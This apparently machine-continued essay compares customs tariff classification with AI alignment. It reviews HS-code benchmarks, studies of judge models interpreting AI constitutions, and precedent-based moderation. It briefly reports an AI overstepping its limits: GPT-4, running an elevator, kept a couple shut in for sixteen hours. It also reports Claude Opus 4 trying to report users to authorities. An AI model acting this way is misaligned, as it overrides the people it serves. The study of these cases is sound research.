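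Amendments are slower still. A country that proposed a change in July 2019, when the last review began, will have waited eight and a half years when HS 2028 takes effect. Even a change agreed in the review's final month will take effect two and a half years later. A faster cycle would shorten the wait, but every new edition makes importers recheck their codes and governments rewrite their tariffs, and a product that looks important one year may be gone by the next edition.

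The two delays also add up. American courts apply the tariff in force on the date of importation, so Restani used the 2020 edition in 2026. If a company imports a hard-to-classify supplement in December 2027 and its case takes as long as Blue Sky's, a judge will decide in 2033 whether it is a food or a medicine, under headings written before supplements had their own.

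## How predictable are the results, for people and for language models?

An importer pricing a shipment of supplements in 2027 needs to know the product's tariff code before it ships, and a court judgment in 2033 would come too late. Classification is predictable for that importer if competent people, working separately, would all give the product the same code in advance. Their reasons should also determine the code of the next similar product, so that the importer doesn't have to ask again whenever the recipe changes.

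A procedure can meet one part of this standard and fail another. The holder of a binding ruling knows the answer in advance, but the ruling isn't evidence that a second official would have agreed. The 2025 ruling on weekly organizers gave an answer without reasons, so Blue Sky could learn almost nothing from it about its own planners.

### How often importers get the code wrong

Canada's border agency checked certain kinds of goods and found that importers had misclassified about 20% of them, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 2—Customs Duties* (2017). In its targeted checks for the 2015–16 fiscal year, the agency found that importers owed another $42 million, about half of it because of misclassification.

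The audit doesn't support Grainger's use of the 20%, in *Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies* (2024), as an estimate for all goods brought into Canada that year. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee describes a rate of over 20% from 15 years of checks on specific goods, some random and some targeted. Targeted checks go where the agency already expects trouble. For example, A & Customs Brokers' *Trade Compliance Verifications* (2017) lists a third round of checks on curling irons, made because importers might be declaring flat irons as curling irons, which were duty-free. Checks on goods like these will find more errors than checks on a random container would.

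The 20% figure also reflects several causes. An importer who declares a flat iron as a curling iron may have overlooked the right tariff item, may not know exactly what is in the box, or may be cheating. The European Court of Auditors' *Import procedures* (2017) lists deliberately switching to a lower-duty classification as one way importers evade duty. The Canadian auditors found that descriptions on import forms were often incomplete or wrong, which could be due to carelessness or fraud.

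Some goods are hard to classify because importers don't know the codes, and others because experts could disagree about which code applies. Grainger's list of difficult classifications, drawn from interviews with people in industry and government, includes both kinds. Importers put some goods under "other" because they didn't know of a more specific code, a problem that a better search tool would fix. The list also includes food supplements that medical staff give to kidney patients. These are close to prescription medicines, and two experts could read every relevant heading and note and still disagree about how to classify them. The list doesn't show how common each kind of difficulty is.

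### How often officials disagree

Officials withdraw few of their own rulings. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Special Report No 2/2008 concerning Binding Tariff Information (BTI)* (2008), EU member states issued 46,066 binding rulings in 2006 and withdrew 1,134 that year because the classification was wrong. The European Commission replied that these withdrawals were less than 1% of the rulings in force.

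That percentage makes the rulings look slightly more reliable than they were, because a ruling then lasted up to six years and officials had several years in which to find it wrong. Dividing the withdrawals by the number of rulings issued that year gives about 2.5%. If the numbers are fairly steady, this is a better estimate of the share that officials eventually withdraw. The same calculation for 2005 gives 2.6%.

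Even the 2.5% figure includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The auditors were worried about importers who apply for rulings in several countries and then use the one with the lowest duty. Officials were supposed to search a shared database for conflicting rulings before issuing a new one. In three of the six countries the auditors examined, officials either skipped this check in most cases or kept no record of it.

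When member states issued conflicting rulings and could not settle the matter, the case went to a committee in Brussels. The committee received 156 classification cases from 2004 to 2006, very few compared with the more than 40,000 rulings issued each year. But two countries seldom ruled on the same product. Germany, the United Kingdom and France issued three-quarters of the rulings in 2006, while Greece issued six. The 156 cases therefore include only disagreements that came to light. The auditors did not measure the rate of disagreement, which would require sending the same products to several customs offices and comparing the answers.

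They did find that importers generally follow the rulings they have. They examined 185 import declarations for signs that ruling holders were declaring the goods under another code and found none. So a ruling seems to make the treatment of one company's product predictable, at least within the EU, though nobody knows how predictable the ruling itself was. All these figures are nearly twenty years old.

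### Why disputed cases exaggerate disagreement

Most products in published rulings and judgments are there because someone was unsure how to classify them or was willing to pay a lawyer. Products that are easy to classify, such as live horses, rarely appear. A simple example with invented numbers shows how large this selection effect can be.

Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 products are easy to classify and 200 are hard. Two trained classifiers agree on 99% of the easy products and 60% of the hard ones, so they agree on 9,822, or about 98%. If importers ask for rulings only on the hard products, anyone who measures agreement from the rulings will get 60%.

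Court cases are even more selected, because an importer normally sues only if it thinks it can win enough money to justify the cost. In the *Home Depot* litigation, the trial court put 105 of 124 light fixtures (85%) in the category with the lower duty, but this doesn't show that customs officials misclassify 85% of all light fixtures. The survey of trade court decisions by Beline and colleagues doesn't show how often importers won, because they counted invocations of a doctrine of deference instead. Even a complete count of reversals would partly reflect which cases importers and the government choose to settle.

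The record also leaves out some disagreements. Officials could disagree about which duty-free toys are dolls, for instance, and no importer would have a reason to complain. Those disagreements matter as much as the expensive ones for judging whether a category extends reliably to new cases.

### Language models on American rulings

The same selection effect applies to a prominent test of language models, because its questions come from customs rulings. For *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) collected 18,731 American rulings covering 2,992 ten-digit codes. They note that a code with many rulings is probably ambiguous or in heavy demand, while a code with none is probably stable or rarely used.

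ATLAS is a version of LLaMA-3.3-70B, an openly available model, trained on 18,254 of the rulings. It was tested on 200 held-back rulings, along with five models that had not had this training. ATLAS got the full ten-digit code right 40% of the time, the best result of the six, and the first six digits right 57.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking scored 25% and 55.5%.

At six digits, ATLAS led GPT-5-Thinking by only four rulings out of 200. That lead means very little, because with so few test cases each score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The extra training did help the underlying model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, a great deal, since it got only 20.7% of the six-digit codes right without it. But ATLAS was clearly ahead of GPT-5-Thinking only on the full ten-digit code, whose last four digits depend on American practice.

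### Language models on ordinary goods

*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used 632 product listings from a large online marketplace instead of rulings. The listings included the sellers' own titles, attributes and pictures. Two experts classified each product separately. A senior expert settled disagreements, and the researchers dropped the product if the senior expert thought neither code was valid. The experts rarely found a customs ruling on anything similar, so they usually had to work from the tariff itself.

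The best system was an agent, a language model that can run searches and use other tools. It used GPT-5 in the open-source framework SmolAgents and got 46.8% of the ten-digit codes right. Yang and colleagues report 95.0% accuracy for human experts but say little about how they measured it.

Both benchmarks are old for this field. More recently, in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen3.6-plus on the same 632 products. Their program takes the model through a fixed series of steps, much as the General Rules of Interpretation do for a human classifier. The model lists the product's attributes, and a search finds about forty possible headings. The model cuts these to about ten by their wording alone, then reads the legal notes and keeps three before it considers subheadings.

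| Test | System | Six digits correct | Ten digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 200 rulings | LLaMA-3.3-70B without extra training | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro-Thinking | 31.0% | 13.5% |
| | GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| | ATLAS | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| HSCodeComp, 632 products | GPT-5 with pictures, no tools | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| | SmolAgents with GPT-5 and pictures | 62.4% | 46.8% |
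| | Fixed steps with Qwen3.6-plus (2026) | 64.2% | Not tested |

The 2026 system scored only slightly higher than the 2025 agent at six digits. Stronger models have appeared since, so current systems would probably score higher.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, tested models small enough for a container terminal to run on its own computers. Without extra training, the best model got 31.45% of six-digit codes right, and the models often produced codes that do not exist. The researchers prevented this by letting the model choose each digit only from those that continue a real code. Like the customs rules, this method guarantees a valid code but not the correct one.

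### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Yang and colleagues had SmolAgents classify each product up to 16 times and took the most common answer, but accuracy hardly rose. Voting should have removed many of the mistakes if they were mostly random, so the agent seems to have tended to repeat the same mistake on a given product.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their steps with a second, smaller model from the Qwen family and found that the two models gave the same six-digit code for 489 products, or 77.4%. The larger model's code matched the benchmark's label for only 406 products. So for at least 83 products, both models gave the same code, and it differed from the one the human experts chose.

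If the labels are right, an overseer who took the models' agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong about those 83 products. The models were hardly independent, since they came from the same family and followed the same steps with the same retrieved text. Predictability requires agreement between classifiers that could have made different mistakes.

The larger model erred mostly in the final choice between plausible headings. It missed the labelled four-digit heading on 158 products, but in 102 of these cases that heading was still on its shortlist after it had read the legal notes. In customs disputes, too, the parties usually know which headings are in contention.

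### How reliable are the human answers?

Zhang and colleagues also checked the benchmark's labels. Their larger model's six-digit code differed from the label for 226 products. For each product, another language model assessed the two codes against the legal texts, and then a person trained in customs classification confirmed or overruled that assessment.

| Reviewer's conclusion | Products | Share of all 632 |
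|---|---|---|
| The rules favour the system's code | 96 | 15.2% |
| The rules favour the benchmark's label | 34 | 5.4% |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 | 13.1% |
| The description or label is faulty | 13 | 2.1% |

Some of the 96 look like simple labelling errors. For example, a pair of Nike running shoes was labelled under a residual subheading, although a neighbouring subheading names training and sports shoes. The 83 are more like the disputes that reach a court. One is the control board of a washing machine, which could be classified as a part of the machine or as an electrical control panel. The reviewer found precedent for both.

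The system's score rises from 64.2% to 81.5% if we count it as right wherever the rules favoured its code or the data were faulty. (Zhang and colleagues give 85.8%, but their own counts don't add up to that.) This estimate is still generous, because the team was checking its own system, the reviewer saw another model's opinion first, and nobody reviewed the 406 products on which the system and the label agreed, though some of those shared codes may also be wrong.

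The audit is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's own quality check. Yang and colleagues had a fourth expert classify a random tenth of the products again, about 63, and the disagreement rate was 2%, or about one product. If 15% of the labels were doubtful, a strict reviewer should have objected to nine or ten. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

More likely, the two groups were applying different standards. Experts who work on the same marketplace's goods may share habits that a customs specialist would reject, and a Chinese customs specialist may have their own habits. The 2% shows that people with a similar background can be very consistent, but not that an importer could take the same product to an unrelated expert and get the same code. The benchmark also left out products for which the senior expert rejected both codes, some of which were presumably among the hardest.

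The 95% figure for human experts also depends on the labels, so it is uncertain too. Even if it is correct, experts could still disagree fairly often. Two experts who were each right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would both be right on only about 90% of products.

### Right codes for the wrong reasons

None of these scores measures whether the reasons for a code would hold for the next product. Zhang and colleagues' system quotes the legal notes it relies on, but they score only its codes. They acknowledge that a code can be right even if the cited rule does not support it.

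The reasons people give can also be unreliable. Yang and colleagues describe an agent misapplying the rules to a silicone bracelet that warns that its wearer has type 2 diabetes. The agent put it with imitation jewellery, citing what it described as customs rulings on silicone wristbands and a medical bracelet. The researchers say it belongs with other articles of plastic because its medical function gives it its essential character. But the essential character test in GRI 3(b) is for mixtures, composite goods and sets, and silicone is the only material given in the bracelet's listing. Their code may still be correct, since a warning bracelet arguably isn't jewellery in the first place. But anyone who learned their reason would apply GRI 3(b) to products it was never meant for.

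Yang and colleagues gave three agents a summary of the six General Rules. SmolAgents' accuracy fell from 46.8% to 43.8%, another agent gained less than two points, and the third barely changed. But the summary was loose. In its example, a plastic cup with a metal base is classified by its original material, whereas the actual rules require GRI 3 for a mixture that fits two headings. The experiment shows that these agents gained little from that summary, but it is weaker evidence about the rules themselves.

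### Did the tests give away the answers?

A ruling is a long legal letter, so Yuvraj and Devarakonda had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, turn each one into a short product description. They gave it the entire ruling and the correct code, so it could have described a product in the words of its heading. If officials had classified an egg-shaped foot file as cutlery, for example, the description might call it "a cutlery item for removing calluses", which an importer would be unlikely to write. Such wording would raise the score of every model tested.

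The summaries could also have lowered the scores by leaving out a deciding fact, such as a weight or a percentage of cotton. Yuvraj and Devarakonda did not compare their descriptions with the importers' original letters, so the size of either effect is unknown.

The rulings are also public, so the tested models' original training data may have included some of them. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks built from rulings, which is one reason they used shop listings.

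A third problem is that officials often rule on much the same product several times, as they did with ponytail holders. If two of those rulings are in the training set and one is in the test set, a model can get the answer by remembering. Yuvraj and Devarakonda chose their test rulings at random, though in a workshop version published in February 2026 they say instead that they spread the test cases across certain varied chapters. The problem can arise with either method.

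Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, measured this problem in a related task, assigning standard purchasing codes to short descriptions of an organisation's purchases. In purchase records from California and Washington State, about 61% of the test lines in a random split had a description that also appeared in the training data. On the California records, a simple statistical classifier was right on 56.0% of the repeated descriptions and 31.9% of the new ones, a difference that a single overall score would not have shown. When Gupta's company used a classifier on live purchases, human reviewers accepted 32.4% of its suggestions for comparable new descriptions, close to the lower figure.

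Gupta also calculated how well any system could do from the description alone. If the word "gloves" appears on ten lines, six with one code and four with another, the best possible system picks the commoner code and gets six right. Over a whole data set of $N$ lines, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\max_{c}\, n(t,c)$$

where $n(t,c)$ is the number of lines with description $t$ and code $c$. This came to 79.4% for California's terse descriptions and 98.4% for Washington's long product titles. Some of the conflict reflects careless or inconsistent buyers, and some arises because California kept only one code when an order had several. But part of it is surely missing information, which no amount of reasoning can supply. The same limit applies to customs. Pictures raised SmolAgents' score on HSCodeComp from 42.7% to 46.8%, and a customs officer can also open the box.

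### The missing test of new products

A product can be new to a model in more than one way. Gupta's new descriptions were often new words for familiar things. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers predicted HS codes that were absent from the training data, with results that depended heavily on the quality of the source data. That comes closer to testing new products, but a missing code can also cover a familiar product. Wheat, for example, is familiar to a language model even if its training data included no examples of heading 10.01, which covers wheat.

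The tariff can also change. Some of the models' mistakes on HSCodeComp were codes that had once been valid, and agents that could search made fewer of these mistakes. Looking up the current list is a useful skill, but a different one from deciding whether a new product, such as leggings when they first appeared, counts as trousers.

Neither ATLAS nor HSCodeComp isolates that skill. The ATLAS rulings have dates, so Yuvraj and Devarakonda could have trained on earlier rulings and tested on later ones, but they did not. Even a split by date would not be enough, because in Gupta's data more than 40% of the later purchases had descriptions that had already appeared in the earlier ones. HSCodeComp has no training set, but its products are items such as phone accessories, gloves and stickers, which every large language model has read about.

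A proper test would use kinds of products that first appeared after the model's training ended. The model would see the importer's description, without help from anyone who knew the answer. Several customs officers from different countries would classify the same products separately before any ruling came out, so that the researchers could distinguish a poor answer from a case that experts also find hard. The researchers would also change one feature of each product and check whether the original reasons led to the right code for the new version.

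Small camera drones would have been a good test case. A model trained before they appeared would have had to classify them under the same existing headings as the officials. If it had classified them as cameras, as many officials did, the researchers could have asked about a drone with a detachable camera, then about one with no camera.

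## Have legal methods of interpretation made AI systems more consistent?

The language models tested on ATLAS and HSCodeComp had to apply a detailed tariff. AI developers usually give their models much looser instructions about how to behave. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic published principles for its model Claude, one of which favours responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run".

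Anthropic trained models on such principles with a method it calls Constitutional AI. A model drafts a response, critiques it against a randomly chosen principle, and revises it. Later, a judge model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes the first model more likely to produce the kind of response the judge picks. If two judge models would interpret the principle differently, the finished model depends on which one the developer used.

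In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether lawyers' methods for reading statutes could reduce this dependence. To show the problem, they told GPT-4 that it was running an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model kept them shut in the elevator, even after sixteen hours of shouting and crying. Locking people in an elevator is also a harm, but Asimov's first law gives no way to weigh one harm against another.

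In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a blog post about the research, Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest a real example. Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for serious wrongdoing, which one could see as making humanity's future less risky. The paper concedes that it is difficult to show that the principle caused this.

### Five judges and 56 principles

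He and colleagues reworded 56 of Anthropic's principles as rules that a response must follow. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families acted as judges. Each read a real conversation between a person and a chatbot and decided, yes or no, whether the chatbot's response complied with a given rule.

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If $p$ is the share of judges who answer yes, the entropy is

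$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when the judges are unanimous and would be 1 if they split evenly. For a three-to-two split, it is

$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97$$

Five judges can produce only three scores. A single dissenter gives 0.72, about three-quarters of the score for a 3–2 split.

In a first round with 1,000 conversations, at least one judge dissented more than half the time on 20 of the 56 principles. The judges disagreed most about whether a response "clearly" recognized a right to equality and protection against discrimination, and were unanimous on this in only 6% of conversations. Five coin tosses would all match about as often, but a strict judge and a lenient one can also disagree consistently, so the judges weren't necessarily answering at random.

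This is probably because most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with discrimination. One judge may decide that an unrelated response complies, while another may decide that it fails because it never mentions equality. He and his colleagues point out that Constitutional AI doesn't explicitly check whether a principle applies at all, so it lacks a counterpart to GRI 1.

### Telling the judges how to interpret

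He and colleagues then gave the judges 12 strategies for interpreting a principle, which they adapted mainly from *Reading Law*, a treatise by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under the Narrow strategy, a judge follows the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Under Broad, the judge asks what the principle was meant to achieve. Under Omitted Case, the judge doesn't stretch a principle to situations it doesn't address, and under Negative Implication, the judge reads a list as excluding whatever it leaves out. Specific over General, which gives a specific instruction priority over a general one, closely resembles GRI 3(a).

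To reduce computing costs, the researchers tested the strategies on only the five principles with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy.

| Principle | No strategy | Most agreement | Least agreement with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| Desire solely humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning: every word counts) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
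| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad; Harmonization: make the parts compatible) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage: a repeated word keeps its meaning) |

Disagreement fell in 55 of the 60 pairings of strategy and principle. But Negative Implication worked best for two principles and worst for a third, so a developer would have to choose a strategy for each principle. Even if a strategy produces the most agreement, that isn't a reason to think it interprets the principle correctly.

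It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the legal methods. The Specific over General strategy reduced disagreement for all five principles, even though one of them, "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", contains no specific instruction for a judge to prefer. The prompts that stated a strategy also warned the judges that many rules are ambiguous, while the baseline prompt did not. He and colleagues report no test of the warning alone, so it may account for some of the effect.

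The researchers checked whether each strategy created disagreement about conversations on which the judges had already agreed. For the principle about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 strategies did more harm than good on this measure, even though all 12 reduced average disagreement. This is possible because the measure gives those conversations, as a group, the same weight as the ones on which the judges had not agreed, which were about six times as numerous. Most of these strategies would therefore suit a developer who cares about the average, but not one who wants to protect settled cases.

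A lot of disagreement remained even with the best strategy. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to expect this when he argued that rules for interpreting rules are also written in general words, so they need interpreting too.

The experiment doesn't show that the judges' answers got better, because He and colleagues had no correct answers to compare them with. If five judges all misread a principle in the same way, the entropy of their answers would still be zero.

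### Rewriting the principles

Legislatures can also amend an unclear law, and He and colleagues tried the equivalent. They had a single judge model act as 12 interpreters, one for each strategy, and chose the five principles these interpreters disagreed about most, a different five from before. They then trained a smaller model to rewrite those principles, rewarding it when the interpreters agreed and when the new wording stayed close to the old.

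| Original | Best revision | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and related rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include no content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
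| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drop is large, but the first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it complied with the original principle. It doesn't condone torture either, so they can easily agree that it complies with the new one. Most of the human annotators who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, the new rule asks for less, and a developer who wanted a model to speak out against torture would have lost something. (He and colleagues discuss this change too, but their text swaps the old and new versions.)

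A simpler rewriting method, which prompted a model without training it, turned the principle about long-term risks into a rule that a response must include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can presumably agree on whether a response contains a song, but the annotators found that the revision had changed the principle's meaning. They rated it −0.86 on average, on a scale from −1 (significant change in meaning) to 1 (meaning mostly intact).

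He and colleagues concede that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. *PNAS* published the study in July 2026 in a special feature on law and AI. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the feature's introduction, lists how to refine rules without settling for mere consistency as an open question.

### What developers say about cases they did not foresee

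In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude. Anthropic acknowledges in it that many questions are left open, and asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, given its text, its explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions. This resembles the Harmonization strategy, which in He and colleagues' experiment reduced entropy from 0.56 to 0.42 for the principle about caution, but only from 0.64 to 0.62 for the one about human control.

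OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on ranking, with "root" rules taking priority over everything below them. Models are also instructed to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions, which gives them some reason to look past the wording when a case doesn't fit.

Models used as judges still disagree about what the Model Spec requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of them as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 36%. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Overall agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles, not from carelessness.

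### One rule at a time, or all of them

A single judge model can also give conflicting verdicts depending on how many rules it is given at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, simplified the Model Spec to 57 rules and gave them to six newer models with 500 conversations. Each model judged a conversation against every rule separately, then against the whole set. If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, the two methods should give the same verdict.

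Legal methods of interpretation often did not make AI systems more consistent. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified this as a violation of the rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but not when given all the rules. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Nearly all the significant changes were towards leniency, including for the root rule about the letter and spirit of instructions.

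Liao and colleagues worry that a long list softens rules that developers meant to be absolute. This is a reasonable concern, but part of the increase could be simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge reading one rule at a time wrongly finds a violation 2% of the time, and that these mistakes are independent. For a response that complies with all 57 rules, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.98^{57} \approx 0.68$$

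With two rules, it is only about 4%. A judge that sees the whole list and finds no violation may therefore be correcting for having been too strict, or it may be missing real violations, as it seems to have done with the melatonin. The inconsistency rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

One of the three remedies Liao and colleagues tried was to make the judge answer for every rule before giving its overall verdict. This reduced inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. Training worked better, reducing the inconsistency rate for one model, Gemma-4-31B, from 71% to 38% on new conversations. They trained the model to make its verdict on the whole set of rules match its verdicts on the separate rules, but said that training in the other direction would have been equally valid. They had no evidence about which verdicts were right.

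The third remedy was to rewrite the rules. Under the two best rewritten sets, about a fifth of the conversations became consistent and only 4% became inconsistent. Both sets added rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. The Harmonized System does much the same with its legal notes and ordered rules of interpretation.

All of this concerns the judges. Liao and colleagues leave open whether more consistent judges would lead to better-behaved models after training, which is what developers ultimately want to know.

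### Definitions that run to 300 lines

Another approach is to write out the hard cases in advance. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this at the technology company Cisco by writing definitions for three categories of harmful conversation: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Each definition lists required elements, gives a decision procedure, distinguishes the category from neighbouring ones and works through examples. The harassment definition is over 300 lines long and combines the functions of legal notes and Explanatory Notes.

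When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, Berlin and Swanda treat this as a sign that the definition has a gap. An AI system traces the disagreement to a particular passage and drafts a change, a person accepts or edits it, and the models reclassify the conversations. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per thousand. With the full definitions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than three per thousand, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, disagreed about ten times as often as the strong ones, so a long definition helps only if the model can apply it correctly.

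People found the long definitions harder to use. Berlin and Swanda compared three human annotators with three models on 392 conversations and counted how often each trio was not unanimous.

| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

They then examined 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most models, and found that the annotators made two kinds of systematic mistake. Annotators chose a neighbouring category when they should have judged each category separately, or flagged alarming words without applying the definition. This is better evidence of accuracy than agreement alone, because it compares answers with a written standard. But the standard was Cisco's own, and people at Cisco made the comparison.

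A definition can also settle a question that should stay open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses using language models to interpret words in legal disputes, such as "landscaping", which can mean making land more attractive or just maintaining it, among other things. A model that gives one confident answer hides the disagreement that brought the parties to court. Cisco's procedure handles this better than most because a person sees each disagreement and decides what the category should cover.

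### Deciding from past cases

Common-law judges rely on earlier decisions as well as rules. Case-based alignment applies this approach to AI. Developers collect past decisions, ideally with the reasons for them, and a model uses the most relevant ones to handle a new case. In 2023, Feng and colleagues proposed building such collections, and Chen and Zhang have tested the use of precedents with people and language models.

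*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) directly compared past decisions with written rules as guidance for models. Two researchers each labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its policy, and a third settled disagreements. Models then judged the posts using either the written policy or examples of earlier moderation decisions. The models were scored by $F_1$, which combines the share of flagged posts that broke the policy with the share of violations the model caught.

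For ordinary posts, precedents seem to work about as well as rules. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model scored 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with past decisions, while Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Only about 27 of the posts were violations, so the 0.01 difference is not meaningful. With past decisions, the leading models also took about three times as long and cost about three times as much to run.

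This experiment also shows that a judge who finds fewer violations after reading more isn't necessarily getting worse. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the models detailed rules and exceptions as well as the names of the violations, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and their scores against the human labels rose by up to 25%. The result may not carry over to Liao and colleagues' experiment, which added unrelated rules rather than further explanation of the same categories.

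Precedents may have a bigger advantage when the policy changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that finds similar past cases and classifies the new one by a vote among their labels. To apply a new policy, moderators edit the library of cases instead of retraining the model, much as customs officials can revoke a ruling without retraining every officer. But the vote ignores the reasons behind the past decisions. If the precedents were customs rulings, the system could classify a new drone as a "camera" without checking whether it had one.

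### How far the comparison with judges goes

Caputo argues in a 2025 law review article, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, that judging and AI alignment have the same structure. A judge extends the pattern of earlier decisions to a new case, and a language model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt. Often more than one extension fits the earlier decisions or data equally well. A judge then chooses by appeal to principle or policy, and alignment is an attempt to give models a similar basis for choosing.

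Caputo connects Constitutional AI with Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret law in light of its principles, and case-based alignment with Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy. Developers could combine the two, using cases to make principles more definite and principles to choose between cases. Caputo also cites two obstacles that Hart identified for people writing rules for the future. They don't know what facts will arise, and they haven't fully settled their own aims. The governments that promised duty-free computer monitors in 1996 had both problems.

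The comparison is weaker for training data than for precedent. A precedent can bind a judge who disagrees with it and normally comes with published reasons. Training data makes some outputs more likely than others, but most of it comes without an explanation of which features mattered. This was the problem with the yellow gem and the red line in Langosco and colleagues' maze.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys three uses of law in alignment. AI systems could obey the content of laws, use legal methods of interpretation in new situations, or borrow legal structures for problems of trust and cooperation. The survey's main argument is about legitimacy. Democratic laws come from public procedures that people can contest, while a company writes its own model's specification, often with little public input. This would be a reason to use law even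 if doing so didn't make models more consistent.

In their survey, Kolt and colleagues also call legal alignment a "lower bound" that other safety methods must supplement. They add that legal concepts such as intent may not suit machines, and that someone must decide which country's law applies. They think AI systems cannot yet make the complex value judgements that reasoning from precedent requires, though they expect models to improve.

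None of these experiments uses customs law, and any alignment method based on it is not well known. The Specific over General strategy comes closest to customs law, but He and colleagues took it from a general treatise on legal texts. They also tested each strategy alone. Narrow and Broad can give opposite answers about the same response, and nothing in the list of 12 determines which should prevail. The results therefore don't show whether an ordered procedure like the one in customs law would make the judges agree more.

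## Which customs procedures could AI systems and their overseers use, and where does the comparison fail?

An ordered procedure would be most useful to an AI system when one request falls under several rules, as a mixed product falls under several headings. Suppose a company runs an assistant with three sets of rules. The fiction rules allow almost any invented content. The medical rules allow general information but leave doses for a particular patient to a doctor or pharmacist. The software rules require complete, working code. A user asks for a game in which the player runs a field hospital, types in each patient's weight and gets the correct dose of a real drug.

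### Ordered tests

A language model asked for a tariff code in a single step tends to classify the product by one aspect, most often its material, and ignore the rules that give another aspect priority. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a 1.75 mm filament made of polylactic acid, a plastic. A model may classify it by its polymer, under 3907.70, with a fluent explanation that cites rules. But under the chapter notes, form takes priority, so the filament belongs in heading 39.16.

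The assistant could make the same mistake by noticing only that the user wants a game. Under an ordered procedure, it would first list every set of rules whose wording covers the request, then apply any note that includes or excludes it, and then compare the remaining sets. All three sets cover the game. A note extending the medical rules to real doses in any format, including fiction, would settle the matter before the comparison, but the company never wrote one.

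The overseers' job is to write the order and the notes and to check each step's output. In Zhang and colleagues' system, each step is a separate call to the model with fixed input and output formats, so an engineer can trace a wrong code to the step that caused it. The overseers also need a reason for the order they choose, since a model that follows a bad order will be consistently wrong.

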